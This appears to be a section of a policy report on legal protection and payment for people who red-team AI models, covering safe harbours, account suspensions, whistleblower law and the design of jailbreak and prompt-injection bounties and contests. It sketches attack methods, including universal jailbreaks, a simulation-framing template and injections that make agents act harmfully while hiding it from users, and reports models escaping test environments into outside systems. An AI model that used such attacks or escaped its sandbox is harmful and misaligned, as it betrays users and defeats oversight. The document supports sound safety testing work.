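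The policy protects someone who tricks an AI agent into handing over passwords, but it is poorly suited to much AI testing. A tester who shows that a hiring assistant marks down women's applications has found a serious flaw, but hardly a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that existing protections may not cover researchers who test AI for inaccuracy, toxic language and fake intimate images. The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent a civil suit, and a later administration could withdraw it.

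In some jurisdictions, it can be a crime to make an image generator produce illegal material, even to test its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues recommend clear government guidelines for such cases and, where appropriate, a legal safe harbour.

AI researchers have also sought protection through copyright law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from Section 1201. In 2023 and 2024 researchers asked for one to cover "trustworthiness" research, such as testing whether a model produces biased or sexually explicit material. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Office supporting specific protections for AI research. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office refused and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

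The refusal gave the researchers part of what they wanted, because it rested on the Office's conclusion that Section 1201 doesn't apply to three common practices: using jailbreaks, opening a new account after a ban, and avoiding limits on how fast a user can send requests. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reports that the Office blamed the researchers' difficulties on companies' control of their own platforms. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, disagreed with the refusal.

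A tester threatened with a Section 1201 claim over an ordinary jailbreak can now cite that conclusion, but it is weaker than an exemption. Someone who breaks encryption for a purpose other than security research may still be liable. The Office's view of Section 1201 does not affect claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it does not stop a company from closing the new account as well.

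In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which drew opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for good-faith security research, which drew four renewal petitions, should therefore survive. The Office has sorted requests for new or broader exemptions into ten groups, and supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

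Other countries offer no easy model. In June 2026 *Policy Pulse* noted that a defence proposed in Britain would cover only 300 of the country's 69,600 security researchers. In July five agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published a guide for organisations that receive reports of flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, the guide includes model wording for a safe harbour that depends on a tester's good-faith effort to comply. That is a better condition than Latvia's, because testers can control their own efforts, but organisations can choose whether to adopt the wording.

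### Suspended accounts

Even a perfect legal safe harbour would not stop a developer from closing a tester's account. For testers who never expected a lawsuit, this is the more realistic threat. The technical safe harbour therefore first commits the developer to making all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The developer also promises not to restrict research because the results might damage its interests.

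Before the research starts, the developer offers an access programme in which independent reviewers consider proposals promptly and transparently. Afterwards, anyone who loses an account can appeal, and the developer restores the account if the work was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest combining the two, because a reviewer can judge an appeal more easily if the researcher registered the plan beforehand.

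Suppose a university team wants to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It files a form listing its members, their university, the account they will use, the forbidden topics they will raise and the dates of the test. Two weeks later, the developer's software flags the account. If there is no form, the developer can suspend the account as usual. If there is one, the developer checks whether the team belongs to a recognised institution, whether its questions match the plan, and whether it has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw early. If the developer still has doubts, it can suspend the account and contact the university. The team can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would apply published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

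The developer could also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each institution would have its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of them. Delegating approval would reduce favouritism, provided that the developer didn't choose only friendly institutions. Meta had already shared data on its social media users through the University of Michigan.

The plan's weakness is that it depends on institutions. An artist who works alone, like the one Midjourney suspended, might fail the first check even if the research was careful. Such people sometimes notice problems that university teams don't look for, so a developer that wants their findings needs another way to vet them, such as checking their record of earlier responsible reports.

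### What developers have promised

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers' policies in early 2024. None offered a full legal safe harbour for research beyond security, though OpenAI came closest after reading a draft of the proposal.

| Developer | Legal protection in early 2024 | Appeal after suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research", with some doubt about what that included | Yes |
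| Google | None | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only, with Meta as sole judge | No |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |
| Cohere | No legal promise, though its policy allowed stress testing if testers reported harmful output immediately | No |

Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they blocked a request. OpenAI's change is encouraging because it shows that a developer may widen its promise if researchers suggest the wording. But having an appeal process doesn't guarantee a fair hearing, and none of the three companies that offered one disclosed how often it restored a researcher's account.

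Progress over the following year was slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour the same month, but defined protected research as testing or investigating a security flaw, which would probably exclude a study of whether an IBM model was biased.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Unlike older safe harbours, it covers tests for unintended outputs and for ways around a model's safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), organisations that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service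 and support researchers if a third party brings a claim.

HackerOne also says that an organisation can't decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to accepted practice in security research. The organisation can't withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. Protection should also apply from the start of the research, since a tester who has to accept certain terms when submitting a report can't be sure that work already done is protected.

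These rules are better than those of Meta and Anthropic in 2024, though HackerOne names no arbitrator for disputes over what counts as accepted practice. The framework is also optional. New HackerOne customers get the older safe harbour for security research by default but must opt in to the one for AI. It covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't change the list of systems open to testing, so a company could display the badge while listing only its website. The commitments are mainly about legal action and don't include a promise to restore suspended accounts.

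### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Developers have a reasonable objection to protecting testers from penalty. If researchers may ask a model for a bomb recipe, people who want a bomb recipe will call themselves researchers, and punishing them later won't take the recipe back.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects people based on what they did, whatever they call themselves. Someone who uses the recipe, or publishes it without telling the developer, has broken the conditions and is not protected. The developer can keep its filters running and keep suspending unregistered accounts.

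Registration is the main safeguard against users who falsely claim to be researchers. Suppose a developer flags 100,000 accounts in a month, of which 100 belong to researchers. If only 1 percent of the other users claim to be researchers, the developer receives 999 false claims and 100 true ones, so about 9 percent of claims are true. If registration through a university stops 99 percent of the false claims, about 10 remain, and the share of true claims rises to about 91 percent. However, some honest researchers won't have registered.

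The reply is less convincing for the most dangerous subjects. A single correct answer about making a pathogen could do great harm that no later investigation would repair. It makes sense to limit such tests to people the developer has vetted, to have them work in a closed environment, and to let them record that a safeguard failed without keeping the full answer. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot insults people shouldn't have to meet the same conditions. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but say the question needs more empirical study.

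### Future access and work

A developer can also punish a tester without a lawsuit or suspension, by not inviting them back. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre said that some researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. Researchers have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes. Some applicants never hear back, and those who are rejected may not be told why.

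A safe harbour does little to protect testers from being passed over after a harsh report, because a developer can usually find an innocent reason to choose someone else. The best remedy may be to take the choice away from the people whose product is under test. An outside body could select the testers, or the sponsor could hire them for several exercises at once, so that a harsh report on the first wouldn't lose them the second. A published deadline and a written reason for each rejection would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

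This problem is growing as developers restrict their most capable models. In September 2026 *Policy Pulse* reported that OpenAI and Google were limiting advanced hacking capabilities to vetted users without publishing the criteria. There are good reasons to keep such capabilities from strangers, but vetting also lets a developer exclude its critics, and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so.

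Testers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In July 2026 Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and got into systems at three organisations. The company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, along with its own. Outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use a hardened environment with no internet access by default. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it stopped outsiders from examining the models' hacking abilities just after those abilities had caused an incident.

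### Employees

Employees rarely have to fear a lawsuit for testing their employer's model, since testing it is their job. They are more likely to lose a promotion, an interesting assignment or the job itself, especially if their findings set back a senior colleague's project. A safe harbour for outside testers does not protect them from these penalties, so employees depend on company policy and whistleblower law.

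California's SB 53 has protected some testers since January 2026. It covers employees of companies developing the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

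Few of a red team's findings would qualify as catastrophic risks under SB 53, which defines these as dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who reports that a chatbot gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers may have found something that will kill people, but probably not more than 50 in one incident. The law's protection also excludes contracted testers, who are easier to dismiss than employees.

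European rules cover more people. The EU's AI Act extends the protection of the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. But whoever reports must have reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, and many failures that a developer should fix break no law.

Whistleblower law is designed for the rare occasion when someone has to go over a manager's head, but a red team reports failures every week. Who the team reports to matters more than the law in protecting its members from small penalties that they could never prove in court, such as a lukewarm appraisal after a finding delayed a launch.

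### Whether protection brings out more reports

Aviation has the longest experience with protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 so that people don't have to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports.

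The FAA doesn't use the reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent NASA a report within ten days.

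The system has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. This suggests that many people trust it, but it doesn't show how many would have reported without the waiver. Air traffic has grown since 1976, and some pilots presumably file mainly as insurance in case the FAA has noticed their mistake.

In 2001 a Danish law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of penalty. The country's air traffic service received more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone. But the duty to report would probably have produced fewer reports if controllers had expected to be punished for reporting.

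The hospital evidence concerns managers' attitudes more than formal immunity. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected them to make fewer errors. An interviewer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then found that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while those in others feared blame and kept quiet. Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably reporting and catching more of their errors, not necessarily making more.

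Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But the difficulty Edmondson identified applies to any count that depends on people coming forward:

reported failures = actual failures × share that people report.

Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25 percent. The first unit reports 16 errors and the second reports 10. A director who looked only at these counts would praise the second unit, even though it made twice as many errors, and the nurses in the first would soon learn to report less.

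An AI developer could make the same mistake after adopting a safe harbour. If it receives 60 valid reports in a year instead of 20, the model may have become worse, or people may have become more willing to report what they find. To help tell which, the developer can track failures that would have come to light anyway, such as those that cause a public scandal. If minor reports triple while scandals stay level, greater openness is the more likely explanation. The developer can also have the same independent team repeat a fixed set of tests each year. If that team finds about as many failures as before, the model probably hasn't become worse.

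This evidence applies imperfectly to red teams, because pilots and nurses report their own mistakes while a red team reports other people's. The aviation evidence therefore bears more directly on the engineers who built the model, who may know of weaknesses they would rather not mention. The FAA's conditions would also need to change, because the waiver excludes deliberate violations and a red team's attacks are deliberate. Safe harbours for testers require good faith instead, which is much harder to judge.

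There is less evidence from AI testing. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who held back, but they didn't measure whether protection changes this. HackerOne expects its framework to improve testing, but announced it without figures on the effect. Because HackerOne's customers adopt the AI safe harbour at different times, a researcher could compare the change in the number of distinct, valid failures reported to a programme after adoption with the change over the same period at similar programmes that hadn't yet adopted it. The comparison would have to allow for other changes, such as a company raising its bounties in the same month.

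## Paying for failures: wages, bounties and contests

Payment gives people a reason to spend a week looking for a failure, whereas protecting testers only removes a reason to keep quiet about one. The terms of payment also affect which failures people look for.

### What each scheme rewards

Testers paid a wage earn the same whether they find ten failures or none, so they can spend a week on an idea that may not work and tell their colleagues if it doesn't. The sponsor can also assign them to the dull parts of a system. But a wage gives testers no financial reason to try hard, and a manager often can't tell a careful tester who found nothing from an idle one. Managers may then start judging testers by how many failures they find, and testers who notice will behave much as if they were on a bounty.

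A bounty pays for each finding that the sponsor accepts. It costs little when nobody finds anything, and it reaches people the sponsor would not have thought to hire. But testers are not paid for searches that fail, so they tend to look where they expect quick results. They also have to work to the sponsor's definition of a finding. If a bank pays only for leaked account balances, a tester who notices that its assistant gives ruinous investment advice earns nothing for reporting it.

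Contests reward participants by rank, which gives them a reason to hide good methods from one another until the contest closes. The scoring formula also strongly influences what they try. Under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the trade body for mobile networks, participants choose their own tasks within a category and are ranked by how many they complete in 25-minute sessions. This gives them a reason to start with the easiest tasks. Ties go to whoever has the higher success rate, which slightly discourages attempts that are likely to fail.

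Special prizes have similar effects. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest in which hundreds of people made nearly 330,000 attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing secret phrases. Attacks scored higher if they used fewer tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. Short attacks are easy to study, but the rule discouraged attacks that work gradually over a long conversation. A prize for the first success rewards speed, and someone who finds the same failure an hour later gets nothing. A prize for the most varied attacks encourages people to vary their attacks in the ways the organiser measures.

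### A tester's expected pay

Suppose a tester has a 2 percent chance of winning a $25,000 prize. On average, the attempt is worth 0.02 × $25,000 = $500. If it takes 40 hours, the tester earns an average of $12.50 an hour before tax and the cost of using the model. Most attempts would earn nothing, and a tester making one a week would need 35 weeks to have a better than even chance of winning at least once. For the average earnings to match a guaranteed wage of $50 an hour, the prize would have to be $100,000.

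If 50 people each make the attempt independently and only the first success wins, the sponsor gets 2,000 hours of work for at most $25,000. There is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one of them succeeds, so the expected cost is about $15,900, or $8 an hour. That is also what the testers can expect to earn on average. The $12.50 estimate is too high because it leaves out the chance that someone else succeeds first.

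People still enter, some for the money and others because they enjoy the work, want a reputation, or hope for a job. A skilled tester with a 10 percent chance of winning and no close rivals can expect $62.50 an hour. A large prize with long odds therefore tends to attract people who are very confident or don't need the money. It is less suitable for a nurse who would be good at spotting dangerous medical advice but can't give up a week's pay for a 2 percent chance of winning.

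Anthropic's contest in February 2025 provides a real figure for comparison. Members of the public tried to pass eight levels of difficulty by getting past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check requests and replies for help with weapons such as chemical or biological ones. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. This averages about $15 an hour, but only four people passed all eight levels.

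### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers with a private bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months, and none succeeded. That version also refused many harmless requests, which made it easier to defend than a product people would want to use. The later public contest tested a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, and one of the four people who passed every level used a universal jailbreak.

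The laboratories kept this design when they began offering bounties for failures related to biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic raised its top payment for a universal jailbreak to $25,000. Two months later OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions with one method, and $10,000 to the first to get all ten answers with several methods. It repeated the offer for GPT-5. OpenAI (2026) describes such bounties as occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join.

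These bounties reward methods instead of single dangerous answers. A tester who gets one such answer after hundreds of tries was probably lucky and earns nothing. A method that works on ten different questions is more useful to a real attacker and more informative for the blue team, because it points to a weakness in the safeguards as a whole. Rewarding methods also means the sponsor doesn't pay ten times for the same trick.

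The drawback is that a method that answers nine questions out of ten also earns nothing. Its inventor has a reason to keep it secret while improving it, and may eventually give up without reporting it. The sponsor then believes that nobody came close. The sponsor could avoid this by paying, say, $1,000 for each question a method answers beyond the fifth, and reserving most of the money for a method that answers them all. OpenAI's $10,000 prize was a step in this direction, but it helped people who had several methods, not someone with a single method that almost worked.

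A bounty that nobody wins is also hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to attract anyone able to break them. An unclaimed prize alone doesn't show that anyone tried, so Anthropic's estimate of the hours worked helps.

### Contests on AI agents

The company Gray Swan has run the largest contests on AI agents, which can use tools such as email and payment systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, they had to get a medical clerk's AI assistant to open another patient's records. New tasks appeared each week, and participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

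Gray Swan divided the $171,800 pool among prizes for the total number of successes, reaching set numbers of them, speed, and being the first to break a model. It used separate leaderboards for these to encourage different strategies. An automated judge gave quick decisions, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes. Appeals matter more when money is involved. Participants then have a reason to look for weaknesses in the judge as well as the model, but they will usually appeal only when the judge has wrongly rejected an attack.

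*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. It focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every task, hide this from the user. In one task, the attack had to make the agent mark an urgent email about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

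| | 2025 agent challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Pool divided by successes | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Pool divided by participants | $86 | $86 |

The 3.2 percent success rate for the injection contest counts every chat as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the chat for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 chats, of which 12.8 percent succeeded. The 3.2 percent rate better indicates how much effort an attack takes, while the 12.8 percent rate measures how often participants were right when they thought they had succeeded.

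Each successful attack cost $4.63 on average, but Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into only 27 strategies, so each strategy cost almost $1,500. Some of those strategies were well known before the contest. They also found that 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, used slight variations of one template that presented the agent's work as a simulation. At the average rate, those 63 attacks would be worth about $292, while a new kind of attack that worked only once would be worth $4.63. The 2025 challenge had similar repetition, and a participant could break a Google model on 58 percent of the tasks by changing only the harmful request in one short template.

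The 50 most active participants in the injection contest, about 11 percent of the total, accounted for roughly 88 percent of the chats, submissions and successes. Four people each wrote one of the four most widely effective groups of attacks. The crowd may be useful mainly because an organiser can't tell in advance who those four people will be. Once the organiser knows, it may do better to hire them, since a wage would let them work on difficult models without worrying about a leaderboard.

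Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan invites top performers to work on tests for its clients. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that the pool of people able and willing to do this work had shrunk, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates as well as cash.

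Gray Swan also offers larger prizes. Indirect Prompt Injection Black, the contest it launched in October 2026, had a $300,000 prize pool from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The pool is seven and a half times that of the earlier injection contest, so the results could show whether more money brings in more kinds of attack or just more attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 challenges since September 2024 and more than $1 million in prizes, but its overview doesn't give separate results for the $300,000 contest. In one set of totals there, 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers succeeded at least once, so about three in four had no success.

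### How to reward rare failures

If an organiser pays the same for every successful attack, attackers earn most by choosing easy targets. In the injection contest, 8.5 percent of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5 percent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. At a flat price per success, an hour spent attacking Gemini would have paid about 17 times as much as an hour spent attacking Claude.

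But the attacks that succeeded against Claude were more informative. When Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 of them on the other models, they worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The contest disguised the models' names, but participants could soon learn which ones were easier to break. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 21,000 per model. People may have moved on to easier targets, although the researchers didn't test that explanation.

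An organiser can correct for difficulty by setting the price of a success against each model in inverse proportion to the success rate against it. If a success against Gemini earned $5, one against Claude would earn $85, and an hour on either would pay about the same. Prices would have to change during the contest, since a model that looks difficult on the first day may turn out to have one simple weakness. Participants might then hold back successes to keep a price high, so fixing prices for a week at a time would be wise.

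Lower payments for duplicates deal with repeats more directly. Recall team X, which succeeded 100 times in the same way, and team Y, which succeeded ten times in eight ways. At a flat $100 per success, X earns $10,000 and Y earns $1,000. Now suppose the sponsor pays $1,000 for the first success with a method, $500 for the second, $250 for the third, and so on. X can never earn more than $2,000, because

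1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000.

Y earns $8,000 for its eight methods and another $750 or $1,000 for the repeats. The sponsor spends about $11,000 in either case, but most of the money now goes to the team that found more kinds of failure.

Payment for duplicates shouldn't fall to zero at once, because a second success shows that the first wasn't luck. A sponsor that uses two separate teams to estimate how many failures remain should pay both in full for a failure that both find. But in a public contest, the second finder should get less, because the organiser can't check who has talked to whom, and two friends could share a finding and both claim it.

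All of this depends on deciding when two attacks are the same. Dziemian and colleagues used a computer to remove duplicates, but only those with identical text and the same target, so changing one comma made an attack count as new. That rule is adequate for tidying a dataset but would be a poor one for paying people. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), on another public contest, reports 208,095 distinct attack prompts from 839 participants, or about 248 each. It seems unlikely that the average participant had 248 different ideas.

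When two testers report similar attacks, the sponsor can't always tell whether one repair would stop both, and so whether the second report is a duplicate, until it has made the repair. It might therefore pay part of the reward immediately and the rest later. The sponsor also saves money whenever it calls a report a duplicate, which gives it a reason to reject reports on that ground. In a contest, the organiser can leave the decision to judges who don't know how much money depends on it. For a standing bounty, the sponsor could at least show the tester the earlier report, with any dangerous details removed.

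A novelty bonus is extra money for a method that nobody has reported before. It is most useful for failures that take a long time to find. If a common method takes five hours to discover and a rare one takes 50, a flat payment of $500 works out at $100 an hour for the common method and $10 an hour for the rare one. A $4,500 bonus for the rare method would make the hourly rates equal. Sponsors don't know these hours in advance, so they will get some bonuses wrong. They can reduce the error by asking testers to record how long each finding took, as long as the record doesn't affect what the testers earn.

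### Diversity rewards for automated attackers

Automated attackers show what happens when a reward is slightly wrong, because a program will pursue whatever earns points with no sense of what its designers meant. Developers often train these programs by giving a score for each attack and adjusting the program to raise the score. If only success counts, the program finds one trick and repeats it. So designers add a second term:

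score = success + λ × novelty,

where λ sets how much novelty counts. If λ is too small, the program keeps repeating itself. If it is too large, the program can earn points with strange text that doesn't work.

Measuring novelty is harder. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues gave points for inputs that shared few words with earlier ones, and also for inputs that differed in meaning, as represented by a second model. This produces a wider range of inputs than scoring success alone, but two requests on different subjects can still use the same trick. The system in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead fills a grid of risk types and attack styles, keeping the most effective attack in each cell. This rewards finding a first attack for an empty cell, but not finding a style that the designers left off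 the grid.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and produced 4,282. Any sponsor who paid by the number of attacks would have chosen PISmith.

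The researchers then used each collection to train the model to resist attacks, and tested the trained models with three attacks they hadn't seen. In the worst case, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11. The numbers are small, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because an unprotected model failed them easily. But the program with more successes also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

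They think the attackers had become stuck on a few tricks. Both programs checked for variety by measuring differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's inventors had reported that it could pass such checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. People who are paid for distinct prompts would probably find similar shortcuts.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives extra reward only when an attack works and its technique is new, which removes the incentive to produce strange text that does nothing. Ready-made attacks succeeded against models trained with PIPETTE less than half a percent of the time on a public test. Attackers who kept adapting for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. One of the models also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks after the training, so it hadn't simply learned to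 refuse. But PIPETTE also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding new techniques.

A sponsor that pays people can use the same rule and pay a bonus for a new technique only if the attack works. People have an advantage over the programs because they can explain in a sentence why they think their technique is new, and a judge can disagree.

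### Floods of reports written by AI

Language models have made it very cheap to write a plausible report of a flaw. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and one in 200 describes a real flaw that earns a $2,000 bounty. Each report is worth $10 on average, so it pays to send as many as possible. If the sponsor spends an hour checking each one at $100 an hour, it spends $20,000 on checking for every $2,000 bounty it pays, while genuine reports wait in the same queue.

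Several software bounties had this problem in 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше*, notes that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying cash after receiving many poor AI-written reports. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027.

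GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, kept its bounty but changed the terms from 27 July 2026. It set lower fixed payments for the public and created a permanent invitation-only programme for researchers with a good record (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public payment | Invited researchers' payment | Findings needed to qualify for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
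| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

GitHub previously paid members of the public $20,000 to $30,000 or more for critical findings, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers and people with a poor record can now send up to four reports before they have to build a better record. GitHub summed up the idea as "You earn more by submitting better." GitHub still allows people to use AI, but Antipov reports that they must reproduce the flaw themselves and show that it poses a real risk.

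The limit on submissions probably does more than the lower payments to reduce floods of reports. In the example above, halving the bounty to $1,000 still leaves an expected payment of $5 for a report that the sender spent $1 on. With a limit of four reports, the sender can expect no more than $40 in total, even at the full bounty. Senders can get around the limit by opening new accounts, but this takes effort. Lower payments also affect skilled newcomers, who earn at most half as much for the same finding until they are invited.

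GitHub's conditions for an invitation still reward quantity to some extent. A researcher can qualify with one critical finding or two high ones, either of which would earn $10,000 at public rates, with four medium ones, which would earn $8,000, or with seven low ones, which would earn only $1,750. Seven low findings may well be the quickest route for a patient person with a good scanning program, who then earns four times as much for each further low finding. GitHub could prevent this by setting a time limit or by requiring at least one serious finding.

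A refundable deposit is another possible remedy. If everyone had to pay $20 per report and got it back if the report was valid, the sender in the example would lose about $11 on each report, while a tester who is right half the time would on average lose $10 in deposits and gain $1,000 in bounties. But some testers don't have a bank card that the sponsor accepts, or are reporting as a favour, and a deposit might stop them from reporting.

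AI can also help with the checking. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. The organisations that ran the search therefore did the checking. A bounty could give that work to the people who submit reports by paying more, but only for reports that include a working demonstration and a proposed repair. A bounty for AI models couldn't require the repair, because testers outside the company usually can't repair a model.

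### Software flaws and model behaviour

Most of the evidence on floods of reports comes from software bounties, where payments have also risen the most. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for flaws in its software, such as a bug that lets one customer into another's account. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoint of the payment range more than quadrupled on average for medium, high and critical flaws. Critical flaws in the main products can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

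Several of the bonuses reward something other than finding another flaw. A well-written report earns a multiple of the base payment, because a reliable demonstration saves the engineers time. Testers who keep contributing move up through five loyalty levels with larger bonuses. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses to draw testers to newly launched features. Such campaigns suit red teams well, because new features have had the least testing and a standing bounty gives testers no particular reason to start there.

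Bounties for model behaviour came later than those for software flaws and pay less. OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded what models say and do. The company said such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026 it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty, mostly for cases where a stranger can hijack an agent or an agent does something harmful. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, gives its top payment as $7,500. The top payment for software flaws was already $100,000, so a tester with the skill to do either would normally choose software.

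The payments differ partly because a security flaw can expose every customer at once, criminals will also pay for it, and engineers can usually fix it. A chatbot being rude in one conversation does less harm and may not be fixable. But these reasons apply poorly to an agent with access to someone's email. If the agent forwards private messages to a stranger, the harm is the same as if a software flaw had done so. OpenAI may move a report from one bounty to the other, depending on the report's scope and which team is responsible, and this could change the payment a great deal.

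The Safety Bug Bounty also requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50 percent of the time, which excludes many rare failures. The rule spares OpenAI from checking flukes, but an attack that works 10 percent of the time could do serious damage. If an attacker hid it in a web page that 10,000 agents read, it would hijack about 1,000 of them. The rule is also hard to apply near the limit. If OpenAI tries an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack that works 40 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of passing. OpenAI could instead pay in proportion to the success rate multiplied by the harm, with a low minimum success rate to keep out flukes.

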